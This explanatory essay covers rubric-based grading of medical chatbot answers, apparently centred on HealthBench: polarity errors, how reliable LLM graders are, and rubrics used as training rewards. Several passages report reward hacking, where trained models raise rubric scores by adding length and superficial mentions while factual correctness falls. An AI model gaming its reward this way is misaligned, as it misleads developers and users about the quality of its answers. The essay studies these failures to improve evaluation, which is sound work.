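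Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes, the score for a single conversation can be negative. The overall result is the unweighted average across conversations.

### One answer, three criteria

Suppose a parent asks how to bring down a six-year-old's fever. The chatbot suggests fluids and paracetamol, lists the warning signs that call for urgent care, and advises against aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. An invented rubric for this conversation might have three criteria:

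| Criterion | Points | Correct verdict | Verdict with a polarity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +8 | met | met |
| Asks what other medicines the child takes | +4 | not met | not met |
| Recommends aspirin | −6 | not met | met |
| Score | | 8/12 = 0.67 | 2/12 = 0.17 |

The last criterion describes a mistake, so "met" means the answer made that mistake. A grader that treats "met" as "did well" will mark the criterion as met because the chatbot handled aspirin correctly, and the score will drop from 0.67 to 0.17.

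A second answer that is the same except that it recommends aspirin should get 0.17, but with the same error it gets 0.67. A grader that consistently reads this criterion backwards therefore swaps the scores of the safe answer and the dangerous one.

Many rubric criteria describe content to avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews, and about 30% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were of this kind. Grading prompts therefore usually warn the grader about them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) prints a prompt that gives "Is overly verbose" as an example and tells the grader to mark it "false" if the response is concise.

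They also describe a second scoring rule, in which an answer earns the points of every negative criterion it avoids. The safe answer then gets 14/18 = 0.78 and the aspirin answer 8/18 = 0.44, while a blank page gets 6/18 = 0.33 instead of 0. The order stays the same, but the scores can be much higher. One model scored 0.212 on HealthBench with the original rule and 0.474 with this one.

### Where the physicians' approval enters

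People express approval or disapproval in a rubric when they choose its criteria and points. The physicians decided that recommending aspirin is bad and that it matters more than failing to ask about other medicines. The grader only checks whether the answer recommends aspirin, and its verdict would be the same if the criterion were worth +6 points.

The grade also reflects what the physicians approve of. A parent might care more about a reassuring tone, but that counts only if a physician wrote a criterion for it.

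This separation makes a score easy to inspect. A doctor who doubts the score can find the criterion that lowered it and check the verdict against the answer. A hospital that wants to give the aspirin criterion more weight can change −6 to −10 without grading anything again. Neither is possible with a preference model that produces a single number.

Deciding whether a criterion applies still takes judgment. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians judged the same answers against the same criteria and agreed on 75.6% of the judgments. Their scores for a whole case differed by 0.235 on average. On cases that overlapped with HealthBench's own data, language-model graders agreed with physicians nearly as much as the physicians agreed with each other (0.67 versus 0.73 on a measure of agreement). Some criteria also leave part of the evaluation to the grader.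 For example, "overly verbose" doesn't specify how long is too long.

The disadvantage of the separation is that anything the rubric omits has no effect on the grade. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had OpenAI's o3 model answer 500 HealthBench questions, then used another model to insert one medical error into a copy of each answer. The errors came from a list of 13 types, including wrong doses and missed contraindications. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

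The most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half, the original answer scored higher than the flawed one 59.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Errors in doses and numerical thresholds were among the least often detected, even though the reviewers were unanimous that such errors matter. This is because a criterion catches an error only if it mentions the fact that the error changes, and nobody can list every number a chatbot might get wrong.

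Adding a criterion for each type of error helped. It caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. Checking each claim with a search engine caught about 78% of a set of errors that the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong.

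*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also describes how, when points are added up, an answer can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. In the fever example, an answer that lists the warning signs, asks about medicines and recommends aspirin gets 6/12 = 0.50, while a safe answer that only asks about medicines gets 0.33. The paper proposes grouping criteria that must all hold, so that an answer gets no credit for meeting only some of them.

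I think the separation is still worth keeping for evaluation, because anyone who reads the list can see that a criterion is missing. Researchers had to test Robometer to discover that it couldn't distinguish one drawer from another. But a high rubric score is evidence only about the criteria on the list.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric score can also serve as a training reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labeling each as essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake to avoid). Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then wrote 16 answers per question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and training reinforced the higher-scoring ones.

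"Rubrics as Rewards" computed the reward in two ways. In one, the grader judged each criterion separately and a program added up the points. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The second method worked better overall. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 score given without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

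In a smaller experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Basis of the single score used as reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

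GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench comparison, so some of the gain could come from learning what this grader scores highly. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this weakness.

Models trained with and without the pitfalls both scored 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model has trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make, so the pitfalls it writes are too vague to be useful.

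Inconsistent wording may have contributed. The paper explains that pitfalls describe good behavior, such as avoiding misinformation, so that meeting one adds points. But of its two printed examples, both worth −1 point, one describes a mistake ("Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection") and the other describes good behavior (an answer "must not incorrectly assume" something). A program that applies the same sign to both will reward the wrong behavior in one of them. A grader that reads the whole rubric and gives one score might interpret each pitfall correctly.

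### Criteria turned around

CLIP often treated a caption with "no" much like the same caption without it, and a grader could similarly miss a negation in a criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two small models, Gemma and LLaMA. Another model reversed the meaning of a criterion, and the grader, Qwen2.5-7B, judged the same answer again. Its verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's.

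These figures look worse than they are, because a grader can be correct to mark two opposite criteria "not met". An answer that never mentions aspirin, for example, meets neither "recommends aspirin" nor "warns against aspirin". The grader marked both criteria "not met" in 82.4% of Gemma's cases and 64.7% of LLaMA's. It marked both "met", which is much harder to defend, in only 0.8% and 3.1% of cases.

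A second, more damaging test kept the criterion the same and had a small model write one answer to satisfy it and another to violate it. The grader accepted about 59% of the satisfying answers and 39% of the violating ones, and it got both wrong in 17.8% of the pairs. Because the model writing the answers was small, some may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. Qwen2.5-7B is also a weak grader by current standards. Farrow and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma in which negating sentences in the answers strongly affected HealthBench scores, so better graders may not have this weakness.

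Developers can also avoid the problem by rewording the criteria or the prompt. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) has a model rewrite criteria so that meeting them is always good. For example, "Fails to mention the recommended dose range" becomes "Mentions the recommended dose range." *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) keeps criteria that describe mistakes, but uses a separate prompt to ask whether the answer makes the mistake, and a program then reverses the verdict.

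### Mentioning a point without making it

Some relevance graders accepted passages that repeated the query without answering it. Rubric graders make a similar mistake when they give credit to an answer that mentions the subject of a requirement without meeting it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The chatbot says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader still awards the points.

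To measure how often this happens, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met a particular criterion but kept the general remarks. As a control, it made another copy that kept the required content but not the general remarks.

| Grader | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without the general remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
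| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the one thing the criterion required therefore changed GPT-4o-mini's verdicts little more than deleting filler did. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some answers, but it would have had to do so in most of them to explain these numbers. Both graders are small models of the kind developers use to keep training cheap. Fan and Yoon didn't run the deletion test on larger ones.

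Mahmoud and colleagues have evidence on a stronger grader, though from a different test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics and examined the criteria on which the model had newly earned credit. They counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

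In 32.9% of the 53,447 cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, the criterion had two parts and the answer satisfied only one. In 21.1%, the answer was merely on the right topic, and in 17.9% the grader inferred a claim that the answer never made. The proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same for both graders, though the stronger one made fewer mistakes overall.

In Fan and Yoon's repair, the grader gives three scores per criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. They also revise the criteria and weights during training. For Qwen3-4B, the full method raised accuracy on HealthBench's hard questions from 10.56 to 13.02, and removing the evidence checks lowered accuracy by 1.22 points. But a different training algorithm reached 13.28 without any of these changes, and each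 figure comes from a single run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Higher scores and worse answers

If a grader credits points that an answer doesn't make, training can raise the score without improving the answers. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of two small graders, the reward rose but the score from three stronger models fell. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, although the training reward kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.316 and held steady.

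A better grader didn't solve everything. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three large models compare answers from before and after the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
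|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Under such a rubric, every added fact might earn points, and a false one rarely loses any. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, since they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance.

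The experiment shows that the same models reached opposite conclusions under two sets of instructions. The instructions for judging without a rubric contained value judgments too, since they named conciseness as a quality and told the models to pay special attention to false claims. Most readers would probably prefer the shorter, more accurate answers, but no people compared them, so this is a guess.

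On HealthBench's questions, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, and judgments with and without the rubric agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% before. HealthBench's physicians put 22.5% of the weight on errors and unwanted content, which may partly explain the difference. Adding more negative criteria might help, though the pitfalls in *Rubrics as Rewards* suggest that criteria written by a model may not.

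Another proposed repair, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead uses adversarial answers to find weaknesses in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

### Checklist, overall score or direct comparison

A grader can check criteria one by one, give an answer one overall score, or choose the better of two answers. The content of the criteria can matter more than the format. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested six handwritten checks in three formats. The grader passed 95.8% of correct reports when it used the checks as a checklist, 97.9% when it read them as a whole in a paragraph, and 95.8% when it scored each check from 1 to 5. It rejected every flawed report in all three formats. With a generic 1-to-5 scale and a pass mark of 5, the share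 of correct reports that passed ranged from 12.5% to 79.2%, depending on which Claude model graded them.

Checklists also make graders more consistent with each other. *Prosa* (2026) ranked 16 chatbots with three graders. When the graders gave overall scores, the two that differed most agreed on the rank of only 7 chatbots. When they used a filtered set of criteria, all three agreed on the rank of all 16. Graders that agree with each other may still disagree with people.

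Direct comparison has the best evidence so far for predicting which answer people will choose. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) cites early chatbot tests in which GPT-4's choices agreed with people's over 80% of the time. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on overall preference in 75.3% of 100 cases. The evidence for checklists mostly concerns whether graders and experts agree that an answer meets a criterion, not whether graders can predict which answer people will choose.

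Overall scores given without a rubric have the weakest record here. They were the least effective of the judge-based rewards in Gunjal and colleagues' smaller experiment, and GPT-4's ratings favored the 710-word answers that people disliked. A rubric helped graders of every size score a practitioner-approved answer above a deliberately altered copy. This suggests that a rubric helps graders detect flaws, but it doesn't test whether they can predict which of two ordinary answers a person would choose.

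None of these experiments tried all three methods on the same answers and compared the results with people's choices, so the ranking is tentative. Direct comparison also has known faults. The order of the answers can affect the grader's verdict, and the grader tends to favor long answers and its own writing. *Open Rubric System* (2026) combines the methods by comparing two answers on one criterion at a time and adding up the results. This lets people inspect each verdict, but someone still has to choose the criteria.
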